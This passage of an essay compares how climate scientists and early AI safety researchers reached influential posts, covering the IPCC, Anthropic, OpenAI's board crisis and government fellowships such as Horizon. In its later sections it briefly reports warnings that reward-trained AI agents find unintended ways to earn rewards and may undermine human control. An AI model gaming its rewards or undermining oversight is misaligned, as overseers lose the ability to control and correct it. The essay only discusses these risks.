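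The contribution of John Houghton, the British meteorologist who led the IPCC's working group on physical science, is harder to separate from that of his colleagues. Governments had agreed in advance that Britain would lead the group, so if he had refused, another British scientist would probably have led it. In 1989 some 170 scientists drafted the first assessment in a dozen workshops. When lobbyists and oil-producing countries tried to weaken it, the scientists had enough prestige to stop the summaries from becoming meaningless.

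Hundreds of obscure people may have mattered more than either man. The IPCC could publish only what every participating government accepted. The American Institute of Physics thinks the framers of this rule intended it to paralyse the panel. The rule proved workable because nearly all the delegates were scientists, who expected anyone raising an objection to give a credible reason. A country without a climate scientist could send someone from its weather service. If governments had sent lawyers, the same rule might well have produced deadlock. This supports training many competent people, even if none of them becomes as influential as Bolin.

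### Posts that governments can take back

Baker's agency researches the climate, forecasts the weather and manages fisheries, but has no power over emissions. It is hard to name a climate decision he made that a replacement would not have made. His predecessor, who had supervised him as a young researcher, was also an oceanographer, so President Clinton would probably have found another oceanographer if Baker had not been available. But the next president chose a retired vice admiral, so the job was not certain to go to a scientist.

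John Holdren, a physicist who had studied energy and the environment since the 1970s, was President Obama's science adviser from 2009 to 2017 and helped to shape his climate plan. But Obama had campaigned on climate change and also made a physicist his energy secretary, so he was unlikely to choose a science adviser who opposed the plan. Holdren did not have to change the president's mind, though he could make useful improvements to the details of a policy Obama already wanted. Despite his experience, Holdren could not ensure that the post stayed filled after he left, and President Trump had no confirmed science adviser for almost two years.

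Robert Watson, a chemist, managed ozone research at NASA, then worked in the Clinton White House, and succeeded Bolin as chair of the IPCC in 1997. He was outspoken about the need to cut emissions. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. Governments elect the IPCC's scientific leaders, as the InterAcademy Partnership notes in its review of the panel's procedures. In April 2002, with American support, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri defeated Watson by 76 votes to 49.

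In terms of the five conditions, Watson had stayed in the field, reached the right post and kept up his knowledge of the subject. He lost the post partly because people were listening to him, and nobody needed to show that he had made a mistake. An expert who may well disagree with a government is more likely to affect its decisions than one who agrees, but is also more likely to lose the job. The trained people who would make the most difference are therefore likely to hold influential posts for less time.

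Removing Watson changed the IPCC's findings much less than his opponents may have hoped. Al Gore, the former vice president, accused the Bush administration of backing Watson's successor, Rajendra Pachauri, to delay action. But the working group on physical science was led by Susan Solomon, an American government chemist who had helped explain the hole in the ozone layer, and a Chinese colleague, Qin Dahe. In 2007 the IPCC called the warming "unequivocal", and Pachauri accepted its share of the Nobel Peace Prize alongside Gore. The findings depended more on the institution than on its chair, so it is also doubtful that they would have been much different if Watson had stayed.

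### A witness, a teacher and a president

Hansen ran a NASA research institute, and his influence came from what he was willing to say in public. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, he told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Another scientist testifying in his place would probably have been much more cautious. Two years later the IPCC still thought it would take about another decade to be confident that greenhouse gases were causing the warming, and most climate experts surveyed in the early 1990s rated their certainty about future warming near the middle of a ten-point scale.

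It is less clear what Hansen's testimony changed. It cannot have led to the decision to create the IPCC, although people often connect the two, because the World Meteorological Organization had asked for such a body a year earlier. Senators had also held climate hearings throughout the 1980s, according to a chronology by Allan (2014). Hansen helped put warming on the front page, but so did the drought. His government post also limited him. In 1989 White House budget officials altered his written testimony to make its conclusions sound less certain. He was famous enough to contradict them, but an unknown official might have had to keep quiet.

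The oceanographer Roger Revelle influenced policy through a student. In the late 1960s he taught Al Gore at Harvard, where Gore learnt that carbon dioxide was accumulating in the atmosphere. Gore entered Congress in 1977, soon held hearings where Revelle testified, and became vice president in 1993, about 25 years after the course. In December 1997 he flew to Kyoto, where countries were negotiating limits on emissions, and told the American delegation to be more flexible.

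Revelle had taught Vice President Gore about climate change, but the United States still did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and his successor rejected it. Revelle also could not have planned for Gore's career. Gore was the only one of his many students to become vice president, and as a senator's son he had a far better chance of high office than most.

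Claudia Sheinbaum, who has a doctorate in energy engineering and contributed to IPCC reports in 2007 and 2014, went further than Gore and became president of Mexico in October 2024. She belongs to a later generation than the Charney panel, and her career is not typical of the thousands of people who have written for the IPCC. In office she has promised much more renewable electricity while continuing to support Pemex, the indebted state oil company that her party sees as a symbol of national independence.

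To judge whether Claudia Sheinbaum's expertise as a climate scientist mattered, the relevant comparison is with Xóchitl Gálvez, her main opponent in the election. Gálvez was also an engineer and also campaigned for more renewable power, so Mexico might have had a similar energy policy, or a greener one, if she had won. Comparing Sheinbaum with her predecessor, who strongly favoured fossil fuels, can make her expertise look more important than it may have been.

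### Why ozone went faster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs 13 years later, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and production then fell sharply. Eighteen years passed between the Charney report and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits only for richer countries and which the United States never ratified.

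The scientists in the ozone case had roles much like those of the climate scientists. Rowland testified before Congress. Watson organised the international assessment of the evidence, as Bolin did for climate. Several people worked on both problems. Tolba ran the ozone negotiations and wanted to repeat their success with climate, and Watson later led the IPCC. Ronald Reagan's administration supported the ozone treaty but proposed further study of the climate instead of a treaty. Since many of the same people succeeded with one problem and struggled with the other, their abilities are unlikely to explain most of the difference in outcomes.

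The difference in cost explains more. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, accepted international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Replacing CFCs even saved money in the long run. But cutting carbon dioxide meant rebuilding the energy supply of every economy. Companies and countries that depended on selling coal and oil had no substitute to sell and far more to lose than DuPont.

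The number of parties mattered as well. Only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first, and members could make later decisions by a two-thirds majority. More than 150 signed the climate convention in 1992. When its members discussed their rules two years later, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers insisted on consensus, which gave each of them a veto.

Better evidence is a less convincing explanation for why governments reached an agreement on ozone before climate. Agrawala argues that in 1985, when governments signed a general convention on ozone, climate science was at least as strong as ozone science. He thinks climate lacked a group of powerful governments that already wanted an agreement. The American Institute of Physics puts more weight on the ozone hole over Antarctica, which gave the public dramatic pictures that climate scientists could not match. Both may be right. News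 of the hole came only after the 1985 convention, so it could have influenced the binding limits of 1987 but not the earlier agreement.

Individuals still made some difference to ozone policy. Without Tolba's pressure or Watson's assessment, governments might have acted some years later, and more long-lived gas would have entered the air in the meantime. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and later research showed that restricting them had prevented a disastrous acceleration of global warming. People working on ozone in the 1980s may therefore have done more to limit warming than those working on climate did.

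American officials thought Tolba had offended friendly Latin American governments during the successful ozone talks, and they wanted to keep him from controlling the climate negotiations in the same way. This is one reason they asked his agency to share responsibility for the IPCC with the World Meteorological Organization.

The contrast suggests that well-placed experts can achieve the most when a government would act if it understood the problem, and much less when it already understands the problem but is unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to solve it. Similarly, an AI expert might persuade a government to adopt an inexpensive test for dangerous models, but could have far more trouble persuading it to give up a military advantage.

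### Emissions since 1990

In 1988, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2005 to be 20 per cent below their 1988 level. Emissions in 2005 were more than a third above that level. They rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

These figures support the harsh view that expertise achieved little. Governments had good advice from the beginning. Suomi wrote in 1979 that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) recounts that at the start of the 1980s, federal scientists expected conclusive evidence of warming by the end of the decade, when it would be too late to avoid disaster. Over the following decades, people who understood the problem advised presidents and prime ministers, ran agencies and chaired the main international panel,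 but emissions kept rising.

In 2001 an American president, George W. Bush, again asked the National Academy of Sciences about climate change. Ralph Cicerone led a panel of 11 scientists that included Dickinson from the Charney panel, as well as Hansen, Lindzen and Rowland. KERA News (2016) reports that the panel found the problem serious and getting worse, and that Bush publicly accepted the finding but took no substantial action. The panel was about as well qualified as advisers could be, and more expertise would not have made Bush willing to bear the cost of acting.

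The experts' effect should be measured against a world without them, so rising emissions do not prove that they had none. If emissions would otherwise have risen by 80 per cent, the experts prevented about 4 billion tonnes a year, more than the European Union emits. Nobody knows how much emissions would have risen without them, and it is easy to choose a comparison that overstates their effect. For example, Charney and colleagues calculated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4 per cent a year. It will not double by then, but climate policy is only a small part of the reason, since growth had already slowed below 4 per cent when they wrote.

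More specifically, defenders of the scientists can credit them with making warming harder to deny. A historian quoted by the American Institute of Physics thought it remarkable that governments agreed to the 1992 convention at all. He gave much of the credit to the report by Houghton's working group, which undercut the American argument that uncertainty justified delay. When Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, he cited cost and fairness but conceded that the problem was serious. Once governments had conceded that, voters and other countries could ask what they planned to do about it. In Paris in 2015, nearly all governments made pledges, although each chose its own and none faced a penalty for missing it.

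Climate scientists can make it embarrassing to deny the scientific consensus on climate change, but this effect is slow and reversible. A government can still choose different experts. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a draft report disputing the consensus, written by five researchers whom the Trump administration had assembled. Many other climate scientists criticised the report.

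## Where early AI safety researchers ended up

The two climate scientists who reached major policy posts each took more than thirty years after their doctorates to get there. People who worked on AI safety in the 2010s rose much faster because the industry they worried about grew enormously. Their careers are the closest test so far of whether people who study a problem early hold useful posts when it arrives.

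### Sixteen early researchers

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe named several prominent people who had passed through the governance group he founded at Oxford, among them Jade Leung and Miles Brundage. That list is open to selection on success, so it is safer to begin with groups whose members were known before their careers unfolded:

- The six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of June 2016 on how machine-learning systems might go wrong by accident.
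- The six authors of the 2020 report on the windfall clause. They stand in for the early governance group, although some were affiliates, not employees.
- The four people who did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about 2014.

Some hindsight remains. People still talk about *Concrete Problems* partly because its first author, Dario Amodei, became famous.

In the table, someone "decides" if they run a company that develops advanced AI, vote on a board that controls one, or hold ministerial power. Someone "shapes" decisions if they hold a senior research or advisory post in such a company or in government. A year in brackets marks a post that may have changed since.

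| Person | Post at the time | Latest known post | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google researcher | Chief executive of Anthropic | Decides |
| Paul Christiano | PhD student, Berkeley | Board member, OpenAI Foundation | Decides |
| Chris Olah | Google researcher | Co-founder and research leader, Anthropic | Shapes |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Shapes |
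| Jacob Steinhardt | PhD student, Stanford | Berkeley professor and head of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models (2025) | Neither |
| Dandelion Mané | Google engineer | Founded SourceCred, an open-source software project (2018) | Neither |
| Allan Dafoe | Director of the governance group | Director of frontier safety and governance, Google DeepMind | Shapes |
| Jade Leung | Head of research and partnerships | Vice-chair, UK AI Security Institute | Shapes |
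| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher | Head of the Centre for the Governance of AI (2025) | Neither |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Legal researcher | Research director, Institute for Law & AI (2025) | Neither |
| Peter Cihon | Researcher on AI standards | Policy manager, GitHub (2024) | Neither |
| Carrick Flynn | Researcher | Lost a primary for the US Congress in 2022 | Neither |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI researcher | Still at MIRI | Neither |
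| Nate Soares | MIRI researcher | President of MIRI | Neither |
| Katja Grace | MIRI researcher | Head of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers (2025) | Neither |
| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI researcher | Left MIRI | Neither |

Two of the 16, or about 13 per cent, have real authority, and both co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Six, or 38 per cent, at least shape decisions. That is a much higher share than in the invented model of career timing, where 15 per cent of trainees on the middle path were in influential posts after ten years. But several of the 16 were already established when the count began, and Schulman had co-founded OpenAI before the paper appeared.

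The result also depends on the date and on who counts as a researcher. In August 2026, a month before Christiano joined the board, only one of the 16 would have had authority. The list excludes Luke Muehlhauser because he was MIRI's executive director in 2014. He came closer to power than any other MIRI employee, since he later directed AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

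### Amodei and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei, a physicist by training, joined OpenAI soon after *Concrete Problems* came out. He worked on safety, became vice-president of research, and led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, Olah and other former colleagues. They argued that the companies building the most advanced systems should include one that took the dangers seriously.

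The clearest early case of Dario Amodei acting differently from a typical chief executive came in 2022. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, that summer but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay shows that a safety researcher in charge of a company can give up a commercial lead, but that one company's restraint achieves little when a rival is a few months behind.

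Anthropic had more effect by setting an example. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied its safety precautions to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. Companies can rewrite these policies when they become inconvenient, but outsiders can at least compare what a company does with what it published.

Running a leading company also gives Amodei access that few researchers get. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to him in November 2026 and asked what Anthropic was seeing in its own research and what governments should do. Burnham very likely called him because he ran a company whose models were helping to build their successors, rather than because he had written a safety paper ten years earlier. Critics also hold the company against him.

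### Christiano in government and on a board

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team examined GPT-4 before its release and later became METR.

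In April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, above all for abilities that could threaten national security. Later that year the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could not have stopped either release.

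Of the four careers, Christiano's shows the closest match between expertise and post. Few people had run tests like the institute's before, and a typical official would have needed many months to learn what he already knew. He also stayed after the Trump administration gave the institute a new name and mission, which suggests that technical knowledge can protect an adviser better than political sympathy does. How much he personally changed the tests is not public.

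He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation lists him only as a non-voting observer on that board. He also sits on the foundation's safety and security committee, which OpenAI has said can delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns.

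Christiano remains a government adviser, but because of his new post he has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, which the government hired him to work on. When two posts create conflicts of interest with each other, an expert who holds both has less than their combined influence.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 per cent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A board member recruited only for business experience would have been unlikely to say so on joining. OpenAI shelved a planned release within weeks, but nobody outside the company knows whether he had any part in that.

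### Dafoe as an adviser inside Google DeepMind

Dafoe was already informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, when he left the governance group to join the company in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that an insider understands the company's decisions better and can advise many more of the people who make them. He also wanted to strengthen leaders whose judgement he trusted.

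His small team tests models for dangerous abilities, advises on rules and institutions, and tries to anticipate what more powerful AI will bring. Its best-documented product is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company should manage extreme risks from its models. Google would probably have adopted a similar policy without him, since its competitors had. But the framework may have been better, or arrived sooner, because people who had worked on the subject for years wrote it.

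Dafoe's role is to advise, while other people make the decisions. According to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), a launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Even people close to the work can fail to change what the company does. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes how Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google, resigned after failing to stop an agreement that let the American military use the company's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis, whom Dafoe had joined DeepMind to influence, had sold it to Google on the understanding that this would not happen, so it seems that even he could not prevent it.

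In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took charge of its models and research, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported later that month that Google was moving about 90 people who worked on responsible AI out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbyists. Some employees feared that the group would lose its independence. Dafoe kept his title, but an adviser whose influence depends on the trust of particular leaders has to earn trust again when those leaders move.

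### Leung in the British government

Leung helped to found the Oxford governance group and then led governance work at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She moved to what is now Britain's AI Security Institute and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025, about seven years after helping to start the Oxford group, she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She would report directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*.

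Jade Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), ministers credited her with building up the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Ministers praise most departing advisers, so this is weak evidence of how much difference she made. It does show that a safety researcher who advises a prime minister also has to help with economic growth, and a government may value her mainly for that.

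The institute is the best evidence of her influence. One of its researchers, Geoffrey Irving, did work there that few career officials could have done. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of arriving he had to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024.

After she stepped back, Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). Yet on 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he used the letter to argue for an international agreement. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which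 he chairs.

The letter came from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete was an established insider who learnt about AI late, having been a political adviser and entrepreneur before he advised an earlier prime minister on it. The institute could brief Burnham without a full-time adviser in Downing Street because it had staff, test results and a place in government. Leung's most lasting contribution may therefore be the institute, which depends on her less than it once did.

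### Expertise, or being early?

In 2018, Dafoe advised people to enter AI governance because he expected the field to grow, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours later said that those who did had done very well in their careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full-time to reduce the risks of advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. In a field growing that fast, people with three years' experience are among the most senior, and new organisations have few others to put in charge.

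A comparison with researchers who were early but had no special interest in safety helps separate the two explanations. In 2017 eight people at Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2023 all eight had left Google, and seven had co-founded companies. Their record is at least as impressive as that of the *Concrete Problems* group, so skill in machine learning at the right moment would probably have brought Amodei, Olah and Schulman much of their success even without an interest in safety.

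MIRI's record supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had thought about dangerous AI for longer than almost anyone, but he and his colleagues worked on mathematical theory and did not build large models. None of the four got a post at a leading company or in government, though they may not have wanted one. Yudkowsky and Soares instead wrote a bestselling book in 2025 that argued against building superintelligence.

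Dafoe and Leung are better evidence for the value of expertise, since neither rose by building AI models. Even so, governments and companies created their posts only because AI had become important. Someone who learnt as much about space governance in 2018 would still not have found an employer for that expertise.

### Did safety researchers make the race worse?

Critics argue that the problem is precisely that early safety researchers reached powerful posts. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* have co-founded companies that build advanced AI. Amodei led the work on GPT-3, which showed how much models improve with size, and then started another competitor. Christiano's work on human feedback was meant to make AI do what people want, but it also turned erratic language models into products that hundreds of millions of people came to use.

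The same thing happened with people who never built a model. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by interesting others in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have written this partly to tease a critic, but Yudkowsky did tell ambitious people, in his warnings, that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful.

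Ten years of access did not solve the original problem either. *Concrete Problems* warned that an AI system trained to earn rewards might find ways to get them without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano wrote in his 2026 statement that companies still train AI agents to maximize reward, and that recent incidents suggest this can lead agents to undermine human control. Two of the 2016 paper's authors now help govern companies that train AI this way. If they cannot stop it, a critic can fairly ask whether the next hundred trainees, in more junior jobs at the same companies, will do anything beyond improving the products.

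Safety research may even help AI companies recruit. A talented graduate who would refuse to join an arms race might join a company that promises to compete responsibly.

One reply is that others would have built the same systems. Google had the transformer, OpenAI had money, and anyone could have discovered the benefits of scale. That is plausible over ten years but less so over two, and two years matter if governments need time to prepare. Also, if another company would soon have matched Anthropic's models, another might have written a similar safety policy. A defender of Anthropic has to explain why others would have built the models without its founders but would not have had the same good influence.

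The best explanation is that the motives of the people in charge vary more than their technical methods do. Any capable company would have made its models larger, but few would have held back a finished chatbot. On this view, Anthropic is worth having if its restraint and example slow other companies more than its competition speeds them up. Nobody has measured either effect, and the effect of its competition may be growing, since Anthropic now uses its own models to speed up its research.

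### Testing the ratio argument

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the MATS fellowship for AI safety researchers, has a different reply. He argues that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities (making AI more powerful), so one more researcher should add more to safety than to capabilities. A programme could then do good even if many of its graduates went to work on capabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The even split is deliberately pessimistic, since MATS' own career data show about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

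A lower ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers does not necessarily mean less danger, because the programme also makes AI arrive sooner. Suppose dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. Without the programme, it arrives after ten years, when safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work. With the programme, it arrives after about nine and a half years, when they have done about 14,300, or 43 per cent more. If preventing disaster depends on how much safety research is done, the programme helps despite the loss of almost six months. It would break even if it sent ten people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety.

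The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, but the 16 careers suggest that they are not. In this example, the whole gain disappears if one of the 500 people who go into capabilities speeds up that work as much as about 4,500 average researchers would. Nobody could do that through their own research alone. Someone who founds a leading company, raises billions and hires thousands of people might come closer, although many of those employees would otherwise have worked for a competitor. A programme's overall benefit may therefore depend more on whether it produces another founder than on what its average graduate does.

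Safety research that improves products causes a similar problem. Each of the 500 new safety researchers would have to advance capabilities as much as nine ordinary capabilities researchers to cancel the gain. Most will not advance them that much, but the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback may well have.

The six lost months also matter more for governance than for technical safety research, so Kidd's argument is stronger for technical work. Twice as many theorists may find an answer sooner, but doubling the number of diplomats would not halve the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. The programme also has to outpace the AI industry, which 80,000 Hours thinks is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff.

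### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the six members, Helen Toner, had been an affiliate of Dafoe's governance group and worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Another, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and led research on controlling superintelligence. On 17 November they and two others dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board.

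Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. According to press reports, the board asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Sutskever lost their board seats.

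Toner and her colleagues held the kind of post that advocates of positioning hope for, but they could not keep Altman out. They had the votes to remove him, but the staff were loyal to him and Microsoft could hire them. More knowledge of AI would not have helped the board, though a clear public explanation or an effort to win over senior employees beforehand might have.

However, the episode is a poor test of whether companies heed safety warnings. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concern about the safety of the company's products. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including information about safety. If so, the board could not have used its expertise well even before the crisis.

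The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are more direct evidence. The company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. In May the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at Oxford before joining OpenAI, left in October and warned that no leading company was ready for AGI.

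Not everyone left OpenAI in protest. Schulman moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, but said OpenAI had supported such work. Leike also went to Anthropic, so some of the expertise OpenAI lost helped its closest rival. The departures left OpenAI with fewer people inclined to object.

Safety researchers still disagree about whether to stay at AI companies. In the week Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Coxon immediately got a great deal of attention, but he can no longer object from inside. Christiano has a vote. He also has an advantage that Toner lacked, because the OpenAI Foundation links his appointment to commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general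 of California and Delaware, and the company might have to answer to them if it ignored its safety committee. But if he and his colleagues ever block a valuable model, employees will still be free to leave for a company that would release it.

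## AI experts placed in government since 2023

Most early AI safety researchers who gained influence did so inside AI companies. Placement programmes are a more deliberate attempt to get experts into government. They select people who understand AI, train them for a few months and often pay for their first job in a public office. That job gives them a relevant post, which most trainees in the invented example lacked. But it is usually junior and temporary, and whoever pays for it may want something in return.

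The main example in Washington is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded with $2.87 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

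Applicants for Horizon's 2027 fellowship are expected to know a technology but do not need policy experience, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They answer written questions, interview, provide references and do a short paid task. They apply to work in Congress, in the executive branch or at a think tank.

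Successful applicants train part-time and online from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. Horizon's founder told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that training takes roughly ten weeks. Fellows can learn how an office works in that time but cannot become experts on AI, so the programme depends on what they knew when they applied.

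Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices choose whom to accept. Horizon says that nearly all its fellows find a place and most get several offers. These results are less impressive given that the offices get qualified workers whose salaries someone else pays, and a better test is whether an office spends its own money to keep a fellow.

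| Level | Typical experience | First term | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | At least 3 years, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, with leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Horizon pays these salaries, plus $17,000 towards benefits and up to $6,000 for training and moving costs. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Fellows at the other two levels may be able to renew for a second term.

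The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in the government. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), it is one of the three most promising ways to bring in outside experts, but federal hiring and security clearance are still too slow for a national security crisis.

The host office decides what a fellow works on, which can include legislation. Open Philanthropy once published a web page that listed drafting bills and educating members of Congress among the fellows' tasks. Horizon does not claim any say in fellows' work after they are placed.

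The process takes about a year. Someone who applied in August 2026 will start work in the summer of 2027 and leave a year later unless she renews her fellowship or finds a job.

### What Horizon's figures count

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed over 80 fellows full-time since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). According to its call for 2027 fellows, over 90 per cent of alumni moved on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Horizon collected these figures itself.

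The second figure is hard to interpret because "policy" can include work at a think tank and perhaps in a company's lobbying office. Its meaning also depends on when the alumni finished the programme. If 8 per cent of them left the field each year, as in the earlier model, 92 per cent would remain after one year and 72 per cent after four. A retention rate of just over 90 per cent would be ordinary for people who finished last year but very good for those who finished in 2023. Horizon could clear this up by publishing the rate for each year's group.

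Founders Pledge wrote *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. Every fellow who had finished by then was still in policy or public service. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but they had reason to speak well of an organisation that had paid them. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers.

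### Two older fellowships

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 people in the 16th cohort, who come from fields as varied as defence technology and climate resilience and advise their offices on AI, privacy, export controls and energy.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress as fellows since 1973 and later began sending them to federal agencies. Scientific societies usually pay for the fellows in Congress, while the agencies pay for most of their own. Paying for a fellow shows that an agency values them, but the agency can also drop them when its budget shrinks. AAAS fellows come from all fields of science, so most don't work on AI.

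Neither programme guarantees its fellows a later job in government. But both have lasted through many changes of administration, even though each fellow stays only briefly.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

The government also tried to hire experts itself. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told agencies to recruit specialists quickly, and the Office of Personnel Management let them skip the usual ranking of applicants for AI posts. A year later the White House counted more than 250 hires, or about one for every 9,000 civilian federal employees.

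Daniel Ho, a law professor, welcomed the direct hiring but warned in 2024 that the "talent surge" could become a "talent blip", according to Stanford Law School. The government had not forecast how many specialists it would need or created a job category for them, although a law had required both more than a year earlier.

New federal employees usually spend a year or two on probation, when an agency can dismiss them much more easily. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing probationary staff across the government, and many of the AI specialists were still new. That month 21 people resigned together from the former US Digital Service, a White House technology team that had helped recruit AI experts, refusing to use their skills to carry out the cuts.

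There seems to be no reliable public count of how many of the 250 remained by the end of 2025, so the loss could be anything from a modest share to most of them. The hiring drive itself created this weakness, because a government that hires all its specialists within a year makes them all vulnerable at once, regardless of their expertise.

Privately funded fellows are vulnerable in a different way. An agency can end their placements without having to dismiss any employees, although it saves little by doing so because a nonprofit pays their salaries.

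### The American and British institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, which Christiano joined in 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its parent agency, NIST, now calls it CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for "Super Intelligence". Its staff kept testing models through these changes. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that the institute had just announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

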